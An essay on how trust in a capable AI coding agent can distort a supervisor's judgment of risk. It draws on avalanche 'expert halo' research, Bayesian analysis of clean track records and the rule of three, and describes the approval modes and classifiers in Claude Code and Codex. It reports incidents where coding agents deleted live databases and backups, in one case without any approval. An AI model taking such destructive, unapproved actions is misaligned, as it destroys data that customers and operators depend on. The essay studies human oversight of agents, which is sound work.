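# How Trust in a Capable AI Agent Distorts a Supervisor's Judgment of Risk

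## Approving an agent's actions, and why avalanche research is relevant

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, changing files or sending messages. Some of these actions can do harm, so many agents stop at certain points and ask a person, the supervisor, to allow or refuse the next action. This is called an approval request. The supervisor's judgment of how dangerous the action is may depend partly on how capable they believe the agent is.

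Suppose a coding agent has worked on a company's billing software for three months. Its changes pass review, and it has twice found bugs that the engineers had missed. It now asks to run a migration, which is a script that changes a database's structure, on the live database that customers are using. The script copies every customer's payment details into a new table and then deletes the old one. If the copy misses some rows, the deletion destroys them. The supervisor sees the command, a one-line explanation, and buttons to approve or reject the request.

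A supervisor should perhaps judge the same script slightly riskier if a less admired agent proposed it. The script will do the same thing to the database whoever wrote it, but a supervisor can rarely check all of it, and the agent's record is real evidence about the unchecked part. The supervisor makes a mistake when they judge the script safer than that record supports, or when they feel reassured and skip a check that would have taken a minute.

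Something similar happened to Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, an online data engineering school and community. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Rootly, Grigorev said that Claude Code (a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic) was removing duplicate cloud resources one at a time, then suggested a single command that would delete everything on the project's list of resources. Grigorev thought this "makes sense" and agreed, without noticing that the agent had unpacked the live site's list into the same folder. The command deleted the live database and its backups, and the data was recovered only because Amazon, the cloud provider, had kept a hidden copy. Grigorev later wrote of having "over-relied on the AI agent" (Fortune, 2026).

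The case fits only loosely with the worry that trust in a capable agent distorts a supervisor's judgment of risk. Grigorev had switched off permission prompts and gave the go-ahead in conversation. He had also overruled the agent earlier, when it advised against sharing infrastructure between two projects, and he says he is still overconfident in his own skills with the tool. Nobody can tell from one accident how he would have judged the same suggestion from an agent he admired less.

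### How agents ask for approval

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to ask about each action. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or access the network.

An agent makes fewer requests if it needs approval only for certain types of action. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files in the project folder without asking but still asks about most other actions. Supervisors can also write rules that always allow, always ask about or always refuse particular commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar standard preset for the company's coding agent, Codex. Codex can read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. It also asks whenever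 a connected tool labels an action as destructive.

With automatic approval, a second AI model decides whether the agent's actions can go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this as the default for individual and team subscribers from August 2026. A classifier reviews proposed actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the supervisor. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, ordinary approval requests resume. Codex offers a comparable reviewer, which refuses actions it rates as critical risks and allows high-risk ones only if the user has clearly authorized them. Both products also have settings that remove nearly all checks.

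Even with automatic approval, a person often still has to decide on the live-database request, because Claude Code's classifier blocks production deployments and migrations by default. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If the classifier works, fewer requests reach the supervisor, but those that do are more dangerous on average.

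### Trust, reliance and distortion

Trust is the supervisor's belief that the agent will act competently and safely. Reliance is what the supervisor does, such as approving an action without checking it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with machines, makes a similar distinction, treating trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs and reliance as a behavior. Each can occur without the other, so an approval alone is weak evidence of trust. A supervisor with ten minutes left in the day may approve a script from an agent they hardly trust, while another may trust an agent completely and still read every line because company policy requires it.

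Overtrust is trusting an agent more than its reliability on the action at hand justifies. The specific action matters because an agent can be more reliable at some tasks than at others. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how far a person's trust distinguishes between the different things a system does. Three months of good bug fixes are evidence of how reliably the agent fixes bugs, but weaker evidence of how reliably it handles migrations, and hardly any evidence of whether it can identify which of two databases is live.

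A supervisor can reasonably trust a better agent more. Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. After the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, on the other hand, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. A supervisor who ignored every difference between agents would waste attention on the good ones and have less left for the bad ones.

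Trust distorts a supervisor's judgment when it lowers the perceived risk by more than the real risk has fallen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary agent destroys data in 1 of every 200 migrations and an admired agent in 1 of every 400. A mistake by either agent would destroy the same amount of data. A supervisor who judges the admired agent half as risky is correct. One who lowers the estimate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 4,000 has cut the perceived risk by a factor of 20, when the real risk fell by a factor of 2.

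Distortion and overtrust can occur separately, because distortion concerns a change in judgment and overtrust concerns its level. A supervisor who puts an ordinary agent's failure rate too high, at 1 in 50, and then correctly puts an admired agent's at 1 in 400 has overreacted to reputation without overtrusting the admired agent. This also makes distortion hard to demonstrate. An experimenter can hold the action fixed and vary the agent's reputation, but part of any drop in the danger rating is reasonable, so the experimenter also needs a measure of how much of the drop the reputation justifies.

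In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants reported that their permission decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, the environment, and their familiarity with the agent. How closely they checked actions depended on trust, but also on time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

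*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students who used a general-purpose agent, partly suggests the opposite. The students' trust depended more on the task than on any fixed opinion of the agent. They most wanted control when an action was irreversible and other people would see the result. If professionals behave the same way, an agent's good reputation should influence them least in cases like a live database. But neither study compared reactions to the same action by two different agents, so this evidence doesn't answer the opening question.

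### Avalanche danger and who judges it

For more than two decades, avalanche researchers have studied a similar problem, in which skiers follow someone they trust onto a slope and are killed by an avalanche. Ian McCammon, who studied accident records, called one version of this problem the "expert halo", which means believing a person is good at judging a danger because of a good overall impression of them. The literature is still small. *A scoping review of human factors in avalanche decision-making* (Hetland, Hetland and colleagues, 2025) found 70 peer-reviewed papers up to the end of 2022, only three of which used random samples.

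Slab avalanches cause almost all avalanche deaths in North America (Chabot, 2017, *The Anatomy of an Avalanche*). A slab is a cohesive mass of snow that slides on a weaker layer beneath it. It can break while a skier is in the middle of the slope, and avalanches can accelerate to over 80 miles per hour within seconds. The victim or someone in the victim's group set off the avalanche in about 90% of fatal accidents, according to Hetland and colleagues. The decision to go onto the slope therefore usually causes the harm, which makes it comparable to approving an agent's action.

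Public warning services rate a region's avalanche danger from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). The *Avalanche Danger Scale*, the standard of the European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS), gives rough figures for how common each level is and how many deaths occur at it.

| Danger level | How often services forecast it | Share of avalanche deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | about 20% of the winter | about 5% |
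| 2, moderate | about 50% of the winter | about 30% |
| 3, considerable | about 30% of the winter | about 50% |
| 4, high | a few days each winter | about 10% |
| 5, very high | very rarely | – |

By these figures, a day at level 3 accounts for nearly three times as many deaths as a day at level 2, and almost seven times as many as a day at level 1. These ratios don't measure the risk to any one skier, because the number of people who go out differs from day to day. The rating also covers an area and a period of time, not a particular slope, so someone in the group has to judge whether the slope ahead will hold.

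In a guided group, the leader is a professional who decides for the clients. Among friends, it is often the most experienced person, who has no formal role. Many groups have no leader of either kind. In *Skiing in Avalanche Terrain With or Without a Leader*, Guang, Ahonen and colleagues (2024) report that 96 of 221 skiers at one site (43%) had neither a formal nor an informal leader. They also surveyed 215 skiers about their latest trip, and only ten said they had kept an opinion to themselves or simply followed the group. That figure may well understate deference, which means adopting another's judgment instead of forming one's own, because skiers who talked the decision over may still have let one person's view settle it without noticing. Guang and colleagues note that a competent leader can help a group reduce its risk, but an incompetent one increases it when the others follow uncritically.

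### What the two settings share, and where they differ

The skier and the supervisor both face harm that is rare but severe, since most slopes hold on most days and most commands do what the agent says they will do. Because the harm is rare, they also get little feedback on their decisions. Guang and colleagues chose not to judge groups by their accidents, because avalanches are so unlikely on any one trip that a safe return does not show that the group decided well. Hetland and colleagues add that experience does not necessarily lead to expertise where feedback is sparse. Similarly, a supervisor who approves forty requests without reading them and sees nothing break cannot tell from this whether reading any of them would have mattered. Supervisors also cannot see some of the agent's work. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied could follow outputs and file changes fairly well,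 but were much less sure what the agent did behind the scenes.

The leader may also be better than the follower at reading snow, just as the agent may be better than the supervisor at writing database code. Skill can bring more exposure to danger, as it does for mountain guides, who work all season in terrain that amateurs visit on weekends.

The skier also wants to reach the untracked slope, just as the supervisor wants the feature finished. Hetland and colleagues separate perceived risk, meaning how likely and how bad an outcome seems, from the willingness to take a risk one has perceived. A supervisor with a Friday deadline may see the danger of the migration clearly and approve it anyway. That could be a bad decision, but the supervisor's perception of the risk is not distorted.

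The first difference is the number of decisions. A ski party may face a handful of serious go-or-stop choices in a day, while Anthropic writes that permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions daily. Careless approval may then come from approval fatigue, in which people check less carefully because there are so many requests, regardless of who makes them. An observer can find this fatigue indistinguishable from misplaced trust.

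A second difference is who gets hurt. A skier who follows a bad decision is on the slope, usually with the person who made it, but an agent's supervisor sits at a desk, and much of the damage can fall on strangers. On April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup whose software car-rental businesses use. The deletion wiped out months of consumer data and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Nobody had approved the deletion, so it is not an example of a distorted approval, but customers would have been no better off if a supervisor had clicked "allow".

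Finally, the expert on the slope is a person. A ski leader usually shares the danger, and a follower can hear hesitation in the leader's voice or ask what happened the last time the slope was loaded like this. An agent does not share the danger, and its abilities can be uneven in ways that experience with people does not prepare anyone for. It may write faultless code but lack a crucial fact, such as which database is live. Lee and See report that people often respond to technology socially, much as they respond to human collaborators. They also treat the step from trust in people to trust in machines as a separate difficulty.

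## The expert halo in avalanche accidents

On a stormy Sunday in February 1995, Steve Carruthers and two friends went skiing in the Wasatch Mountains near Salt Lake City. Almost two feet of snow had fallen that weekend. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Behavioral Science in the Backcountry*, the Utah Avalanche Center had warned that the new snow lay on a slippery crust of ice and that steeper slopes could slide. All three skiers were experienced. The others thought Carruthers knew the most about avalanches, and he had visited the area less than a week before. Two hours into the trip, they met another party, and both parties agreed that careful route choice was the key to safety. Ten minutes later, Carruthers's group set off an avalanche on the slope above them. It killed Carruthers and seriously injured one of his friends.

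*Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (McCammon, 2004) begins with this accident, which killed a friend of McCammon's. McCammon asked how trained people could look at obvious danger and act as if it weren't there. His answer was the heuristic trap, in which a rule of thumb that usually works, such as letting the most experienced person decide, gives a badly wrong picture of a particular danger.

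### Measuring exposure with seven danger signs

McCammon collected reports of 715 recreational avalanche accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003. The reports came from the Colorado Avalanche Information Center, published casebooks, forecasters' annual reports, newspapers and websites. McCammon gave each accident an exposure score that combined seven signs of danger, all of which the victims could easily have noticed. Witnesses, rescuers or investigators could have noticed them too, so the score depended less on what survivors chose to report.

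| Danger sign | What counted | Share of the 715 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious path | A visible or already known avalanche path | 82% |
| Recent loading | More than 15 cm of snowfall, or wind, in the last 48 hours | 66% |
| Terrain trap | Cliffs, gullies or dense trees that make a slide more harmful | 58% |
| Posted hazard | A regional danger rating of considerable or higher | 55% |
| Recent avalanches | Slides in the immediate area in the last 48 hours | 35% |
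| Thaw | Rain or above-freezing air at the time | 20% |
| Unstable snow | Cracking, collapsing, hollow sounds or poor stability tests | 17% |

These shares add up to 333%, so the average accident had about 3.3 of the seven signs. Almost three quarters of the accidents had at least three, and McCammon knew of no accident in which all seven were absent.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain this. McCammon could establish or infer the training of the party's most skilled member in 484 accidents. In 43% of them, that person had taken a formal avalanche course, and the better-trained parties did not have significantly lower exposure scores. Almost two thirds of the parties knew about the avalanche hazard and went ahead.

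The exposure score measures how much danger a party went into, not how much danger its members thought they were in. A party that crossed a slope with four signs of danger may have missed them all, or may have seen them and decided the skiing was worth the risk. McCammon interprets the accidents as cases where the victims came to believe the slope was safe, but accident reports rarely show what the victims believed.

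### The six traps

McCammon proposed five traps besides the expert halo. Familiarity is acting on a known slope as one did before, even though the snow has changed. Consistency is sticking to an earlier decision when new information counts against it. Acceptance is taking risks to win the notice or respect of others. In social facilitation, people who are confident in their skills take more risk because others are around. Scarcity is chasing something others might get first, such as the last untracked snow. McCammon arranged the six traps into the acronym FACETS, which avalanche courses now teach.

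The halo starts with an informal leader who ends up making the party's critical decisions. Some of these leaders know about avalanches, but others lead because they are older, more assertive or better riders than everyone else. The party credits them with avalanche skill that they may not have. A strong skier who has organized every trip for five years may never have learned to recognize a weak layer, and their friends couldn't tell this from the way they ski.

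Some independent support exists for the premise that the wrong people often lead. Guang and colleagues quote a 2014 study of recreational groups in which Zweifel and Haegeli argued that the leader's role often comes from personality, age, family structure or athletic ability rather than avalanche expertise. That makes the halo possible, but it doesn't show that followers mistake athletic ability for avalanche skill.

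### Parties with and without a leader

McCammon looked for each trap by picking a cue that accident reports might mention, then comparing the exposure scores of parties with and without it. The cue for the expert halo was a clear, identifiable leader. McCammon compared the 133 parties that had one with 465 that had no identifiable leader or whose leadership was unclear.

Parties with a clear leader had significantly higher exposure scores overall, and the gap was large where the leader had little or no avalanche training. Untrained parties that followed an untrained leader went into more danger than untrained parties that apparently decided by consensus. McCammon called this surprising. Members of both kinds of party had little or no training, so having a leader added no skill. McCammon inferred that the parties with a leader believed the leader had more knowledge than they did, even when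 the leader had none.

That is a reasonable inference, but there are others. Perhaps the person who most wants to ski a slope tends to take charge of an untrained party. The high exposure would then come from the leader's appetite for risk, and the followers might have known the slope was dangerous. McCammon didn't measure how much anyone trusted the leader, so the comparison can't show whether followers trusted the leader too much or gave in to pressure.

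The gap also grew with party size. Leaders appeared to make riskier decisions in larger groups, which McCammon linked to classic conformity experiments where pressure to agree rises most when a majority of two to four people forms. Parties of one or two seemed relatively immune to all six traps, and the halo appeared in parties of three or more. A supervisor working alone with one agent most resembles a party of two and has no fellow followers to conform to. If conformity among followers produces much of the effect, the avalanche result is weaker evidence about that supervisor than it first seems.

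### Imagined skill and real skill

Parties with trained leaders, by contrast, did not have significantly worse exposure scores than trained parties that decided together. McCammon classified each party by its most skilled member, so one trained person leading three novices counted as a trained party. Following such a leader apparently brought no clear increase in exposure.

The classic expert halo finding is about leaders whose groups credited them with skill they lacked, so it doesn't support a general argument against trusting skilled AI agents. The coding agent in the billing example really can write a migration. If its skill extends to the whole decision, it is more like the trained leader, and McCammon's data give no good reason to expect that following the agent puts the database in more danger.

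The agent may be less skilled at picking the database than at writing the script. A supervisor who approves the migration because the code looks excellent, when the danger is that it will run on the wrong database, has made the mistake that McCammon described.

The result for trained leaders is also less certain than the result for untrained ones. The 133 led parties were divided among four levels of training, an average of at most about 33 per level. With groups that small, a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance. McCammon suggested that a well-trained leader makes a party more prudent, which is a stronger claim than the finding of no significant harm.

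Training didn't protect victims from the other traps either. Accidents among those with advanced training involved, on average, three to four more danger signs when the terrain was familiar and other people were about than when those cues were absent. McCammon described a learning curve in which people first depend too much on others and later become too confident in their own skill and local knowledge. The Carruthers party, which was trained and on familiar ground, fits the later stage better. McCammon counted the other two's respect for Carruthers as a cue for the halo, but Carruthers did know more than they did.

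### What accident records leave out

Every party in McCammon's sample had an accident. Nobody recorded the parties that came home safely, with or without a leader, so the sample can't be used to calculate the risk per trip for either kind.

Accident counts can't show whether led parties are safer than leaderless ones without a count of trips from the same time and place. Led parties make up 133 of the 598 accidents in the comparison, or 22%, while 47% of skiers in the survey by Guang and colleagues had a leader on their latest trip. If the same share of American trips had a leader, led parties would be about three times safer. This estimate is unusable because many of McCammon's 465 other parties may have had a leader whom no report mentioned, and the survey recruited its skiers through a Norwegian research center and an avalanche course, two decades after the last of the accidents.

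McCammon avoided this error by comparing exposure scores instead of accident counts. But a comparison only among accidents can still suggest the opposite of the true effect. In the invented figures below, leaders make their parties safer.

| | Led parties | Leaderless parties |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with few danger signs | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| Accidents on those trips | 10 | 40 |
| Trips with many danger signs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
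| Accidents on those trips | 20 | 40 |
| All accidents per 100,000 trips | 30 | 80 |
| Share of accidents with many danger signs | 67% | 50% |

These imaginary leaders take their parties into obvious danger half as often as leaderless parties enter it. On trips with few danger signs, they also avoid most of the hidden danger, so their remaining accidents tend to happen where the danger was obvious. Led parties have fewer than half as many accidents per trip, but a researcher who sees only the accidents finds many danger signs in 67% of the led cases and 50% of the leaderless ones, and may conclude that leaders increase exposure.

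The conclusion would reverse if the 30 led accidents came from 10,000 trips instead of 100,000. Led parties would then be almost four times as accident-prone as leaderless ones, but the accident records would be the same. McCammon's records can't rule out that real untrained leaders behave like the safe leaders in the table, though there is no particular reason to think they do.

Interpreting the danger signs also requires comparing accidents with safe trips. A party that skis a known avalanche path the day after a storm, when the posted danger is considerable, already has three signs. Many parties probably do this every winter and come home, so three signs in an accident report may reflect when and where people like to ski more than faulty judgment.

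Another difficulty is that uneven reporting would tend to produce the halo result. A short newspaper item may omit both who led the party and the fact that the snow was cracking. That accident would go into the "unclear" group with a low exposure score, and led parties would look more exposed only because their accidents were reported more fully. McCammon acknowledged a similar problem when adding up all six traps, since reports of well-documented accidents tend to record more trap cues and more danger signs.

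McCammon had argued in *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*, an earlier study of 546 incidents, that outside reports and forecasts could verify six of the seven signs, so reporting errors should be about equal across levels of training. This argument supports comparisons between trained and untrained victims better than comparisons between parties with a known leader and parties with an unknown one. Still, sparse reporting alone doesn't easily explain why the gap was large under untrained leaders but not significant under trained ones.

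Some of the results for individual traps at particular levels of training may be due to chance. McCammon looked for six traps at four levels of training, which makes 24 comparisons, and marked results at the 10% level as well as the stricter 5% level. Even if none of the traps had any effect, two or three comparisons would be expected to reach the 10% level. The overall difference between led and leaderless parties is less open to this objection.

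### McCammon's caveats and later criticism

McCammon acknowledged most of this. He called his conclusions preliminary and wrote that accident data can show only correlations, because nobody could ethically run a controlled experiment on a real slope. He also conceded that avalanche victims may be unusually prone to poor decisions, and that the traps may combine in ways he did not test.

Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues (2020) write in *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education* that avalanche teachers adopted the traps with fewer reservations. One problem they raise is the missing base rate, which is how often skiers in general rely on a given rule of thumb. If 99% of skiers rely on it, it will turn up in nearly every accident report whether or not it causes accidents. Likewise, knowing that many victims followed a leader is of little use without knowing how many skiers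 who stayed safe did too.

Johnson and colleagues raise other problems with accident data. McCammon pooled accidents from three decades, during which equipment, forecasts and the number of skiers all changed. Investigators often can't separate one person's decision from the group's in the records, which is a problem for a theory about leaders and followers. They also know that the slope slid, so evidence that was ambiguous at the time can look obvious to them. Hindsight is less of a problem for some of McCammon's signs than for others. A forecaster had posted the danger rating before the accident, but a rescuer may have been the first to notice hollow-sounding snow.

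Johnson and colleagues mainly object that the traps are too vaguely defined to measure. The expert halo is one example. McCammon defined it as mistakenly crediting someone with skill. Johnson and colleagues relate it to the need to belong and to groupthink, in which a group values agreement over realistically assessing the alternatives. They add that self-doubt, tiredness, cold or fear can make people defer. Guang and colleagues define it as a tendency to leave all judgment to the leader.

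Only McCammon's version requires the slope to seem less dangerous to the skier. A skier who is tired or wants to keep the peace may follow the leader onto a slope that still looks deadly. For a supervisor, the remedy would depend on the cause. Better information about the agent's weaknesses could correct a mistaken belief in its skill, but it would do little to help someone who approves a request because the hour is late and arguing with the agent takes effort.

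### Experiments and surveys since 2004

An experiment with imaginary slopes avoids the problem of studying only accidents, because the researcher decides which scenarios include a leader. Furman, Shooter and Schumann ran one in 2010, which Johnson and colleagues describe. They recruited 266 students from introductory avalanche courses in the United States. Each student read six descriptions of a day's skiing and stated how likely they were to ski a 33-degree slope. The descriptions varied the avalanche danger rating and the cues for the six traps. In one, the danger was high, the skier knew the terrain well, and a clearly defined leader suggested that the group ski the slope.

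The danger rating had the largest effect on the students' answers. They were also more likely to say they would ski when a clear leader wanted to, even after the researchers controlled for each student's general willingness to take risks. Cues for familiarity, consistency, scarcity and social facilitation also raised the stated likelihood of skiing. A mixed-gender group, the cue for acceptance, made no difference.

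This is better evidence than the accident records that a leader can change a skier's decision, though it only shows what students say they would do while safely indoors. It is weaker evidence for the halo itself. The imaginary leader recommended the slope, so the effect may come from hearing any recommendation. The description that Johnson and colleagues reproduce gives no indication of whether the leader knew about avalanches, and a student might sensibly assume that a leader usually knows more than a beginner. The students also rated how likely they were to ski the slope, not how dangerous it seemed. Johnson and colleagues add that each description changed so many things at once that it is hard to tell which of them affected the decision.

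Two other studies that Guang and colleagues cite for the expert halo did not test it. They credit McCammon's 2002 conference paper, *Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, with identifying the halo, but it examined 598 accidents for four other traps (familiarity, social proof, commitment and scarcity). They also cite an online game as part of the support for the halo. In that game, from Couret, Adam and Mermillod's *Modelling risk-taking behaviour of avalanche accident victims* (2020), 278 off-piste skiers chose whether to take a risky route. The researchers varied how well the group knew the place and whether the player had just watched a video of an avalanche accident. Both affected the choice, but neither is a test of trust in an expert.

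The 2024 survey of 215 skiers by Guang and colleagues is more relevant to trust. Skiers rated their trust in the other group members from 1 to 5 and their confidence in the group's decisions from 1 to 7. Those with a leader gave ratings about 1% lower on both, after adjustment for familiarity with the trip and the respondent's role in decisions. Neither difference was close to significant (p = 0.568 for trust and 0.750 for confidence). If having a leader generally made skiers much more confident in a decision, the survey would probably have shown some sign of it.

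However, the survey tests the halo only indirectly. It measured trust in the group as a whole, and a skier may trust four friends equally while believing one is far better at judging snow. Some respondents in led groups were probably the leaders, since 30% said they had made the decisions, with or without consulting the others. All the respondents were volunteers recalling a past trip, and Guang and colleagues did not ask how dangerous the slope had seemed.

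The one clear difference was that skiers with a leader rated their group's skills about 14% lower than skiers without one. The ratings came from questions about whether the least knowledgeable member could assess the avalanche danger adequately and whether the group had a large gap in assessment skill. So the lower ratings may mean that groups with uneven skills are more likely to have a leader, which is sensible if the leader is the skilled one. They may also mean that people with a leader pay more attention to the gap. Either way, these skiers do not seem to have thought that following someone made the whole group competent.

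Avalanche research has few stronger studies that could settle the matter. Of the 70 peer-reviewed papers in the 2025 review by Hetland and colleagues, 50 used convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit, often through avalanche organizations or social media. These people tend to be more interested in avalanche safety than the average skier. Findings about whether they resist or give in to a leader's influence might therefore not hold for others.

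Only six of the papers dealt mainly with social factors and group decisions, and they covered group size, organizational culture, social ambition, moral boundaries and leadership. Hetland and colleagues considered these too few even for a narrative review of the topic. McCammon's 2004 article is not among the 70 because it appeared in the trade publication *Avalanche News* rather than a peer-reviewed journal.

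## How much a clean track record proves

McCammon inferred that untrained parties credited their leaders with knowledge the leaders lacked. A clean record can easily produce that belief, because people may assume that someone who has skied for years without getting caught in an avalanche knows what they are doing. Similarly, a supervisor may take the coding agent's three months without an accident in the billing example as proof that it can tell a safe migration from a dangerous one. This record proves less the more often a worse agent would also have gone three months without an accident.

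### Bayes' rule and the new ski partner

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. In *Know Your Own Competence*, Ebert (2015) applies it to a skier who needs a partner in an unfamiliar area. The skier knows nothing about the locals and estimates that each has a 2 in 10 chance of being a competent judge of avalanche danger. A possible partner then says that they have skied off-piste for ten years, about 30 days a season, and have never been caught in an avalanche.

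Ebert assumes that over ten years a non-competent skier, who is untrained but not reckless, has a 1 in 10 chance of getting caught. Good training is assumed to prevent 80% of accidents, so a competent skier's chance is 1 in 50. Now imagine 1,000 local skiers. Of the 200 competent ones, 196 have a clean record after ten years. So do 720 of the 800 others. That makes 916 skiers with clean records, and 196 of them, or 21.4%, are competent. As a formula:

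P(competent, given a clean record) = (0.98 × 0.20) / (0.98 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.214

Ten years without an accident should therefore raise the skier's confidence in the partner only from 20% to 21.4%. The chance that the partner gets caught in the next ten years drops from 8.4% to 8.3%.

The same rule is often easier to use with odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the partner is competent divided by its probability if they are not. Here the ratio is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1.09 to 4. Even if competent skiers could never get caught, the ratio would be only 1.11 and the confidence 0.217. Any clean decade is limited evidence of competence because most non-competent skiers also come home safely. Getting caught in an avalanche at least once is much stronger evidence.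 The ratio would then be 0.02 / 0.10, and confidence would fall from 0.20 to about 0.05.

A good record can be strong evidence in other activities. Ebert contrasts the skier with a world-class archer, who can show their skill in a handful of shots. Poor archers almost never hit a suitably chosen target several times in a row, so the likelihood ratio in favor of skill is very large.

### A fuller model and its correction

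Ebert chose 1 in 10 as a round number for simplicity. An earlier paper, Ebert and Photopoulou's *Bayes' beacon* (2013), tried to calculate the risk from single slopes. Its skiers go out 30 days a year for ten years, only at danger levels 1 to 3, and meet five avalanche slopes a day. The chance that a slope is ready to slide is 1 in 100,000 at level 1, 1 in 10,000 at level 2 and 1 in 1,000 at level 3, and any skier who crosses a slope in that state sets it off. The untrained and competent skiers have the same appetite for risk, but the untrained skier accepts the danger at half the slopes, in effect by tossing a coin, while the competent skier learns over five years to accept it at only one in five.

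Under the paper's assumptions, the ten-year risk is about 28% for the untrained skier and 12% for the competent one, so a clean decade raises confidence in a partner from 0.50 to 0.55. The paper originally put these risks at 6.7% and 3.6%, which would raise confidence only to 0.508. One line of the code had miscalculated the risk of five crossings in a day, and in 2018 the two researchers, with Ian Durbach, appended a correction.

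The paper's main lesson still holds, since 72 of every 100 untrained skiers have a clean decade. But the evidence is no longer negligible, because with the corrected risks a clean decade would raise confidence from Ebert's initial 0.20 to about 0.23.

The corrected risks may also be too high. Ebert and Photopoulou cite an estimate from Davos, Switzerland, of one avalanche death per 70,000 days of ski touring. If one in ten people who get caught die, a skier's chance of getting caught in 300 days is about 4%. The corrected model gives the competent skier nearly three times that risk and the untrained skier more than six times. If the Davos figure is closer to the real risk, a clean decade proves less than the corrected model implies. The estimates of training's effects are also guesses, as the paper says, because nobody had measured them.

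Ebert and Photopoulou suspect that skiers overrate clean records, because people look for reasons behind events that were mostly luck, but neither paper tested this. A skier who has avoided avalanches for ten years may credit skill, and friends looking for someone to follow may agree.

### What an agent can prove that a skier cannot

An agent can perform far more actions than a skier can cross slopes, which changes how much a clean record proves. Suppose that a careful agent causes serious harm once in 10,000 actions and a careless one once in 1,000, and that the supervisor initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be either. If *p* is the chance of harm per action, the chance of *n* clean actions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The supervisor can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the agent is to be careful after *n* clean actions.

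| Clean actions | Chance of this record if careful | Chance of this record if careless | Probability that the agent is careful | Risk of serious harm on the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.50 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 0.52 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 500 | 95% | 61% | 0.61 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.71 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 5,000 | 61% | 0.7% | 0.99 | 1 in 9,100 |

After 500 clean actions the supervisor has learned a little about whether the agent is careful, and after 5,000 they can be nearly certain that it is. The strength of this evidence depends on how many accidents a careless agent would have had by then. A careless agent would average five accidents in 5,000 actions, so it would be unlikely to have a clean record. It would average only half an accident in 500 actions, and Ebert's non-competent skier averages only about a tenth of one in ten years, so a clean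 record in either case is weaker evidence. If both the careful and the careless agent were ten times safer, the supervisor would need 50,000 clean actions to be as sure as they were after 5,000.

After those 5,000 actions, a supervisor can be nearly certain that the agent is careful, but the risk of harm on the next action has fallen only by a factor of five. It can never fall by more than a factor of 5.5, however long the record gets, because even the careful agent does harm once in 10,000 actions. A supervisor who feels that nothing can go wrong therefore underestimates the danger.

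### The rule of three

The table assumes that only two kinds of agent exist. The usual way to bound the failure rate without this assumption is the rule of three: if an agent has not failed in *n* independent trials, a supervisor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. The bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate. At any higher rate, the agent would get through *n* trials without failing less than 5% of the time.

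*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting on keyhole operations. In the published series it examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, but the true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, gives exact figures for small numbers of trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

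After 500 clean actions, the agent's bound is 1 in 167, which is too high to rule out the careless agent. After 5,000, the bound is 1 in 1,667, which is low enough to rule it out at this level of confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean actions.

The rule is cautious because it ignores everything except the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against using such bounds just to be conservative, since they can backfire in later decisions, and recommends starting from all the available information. A supervisor with good data on similar agents should probably follow that advice. A supervisor who starts from the agent's reputation instead risks producing an estimate that only reflects the expert halo.

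### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

These calculations hold only if the past actions resemble the new one and somebody notices the failures. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, offer a framework for both conditions, which distinguishes the setting where people learn something from the setting where they use it. An environment is kind when the two settings match and feedback is accurate, and wicked when they differ systematically, in which case more experience may not help.

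Their example is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who became known for spotting typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues before predicting the disease, and the predictions kept coming true because the physician's hands were spreading it.

An agent's record can mislead a supervisor whose checks helped keep it clean. Suppose nothing broke partly because reviewers stopped three bad scripts before they ran. If the supervisor then relaxes the checks because the record looks good, the next script will run under conditions the record doesn't cover. Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a manager hires people with high test scores and gives them special treatment, such as excellent mentors. The new employees do well, and the manager gives the test too much credit.

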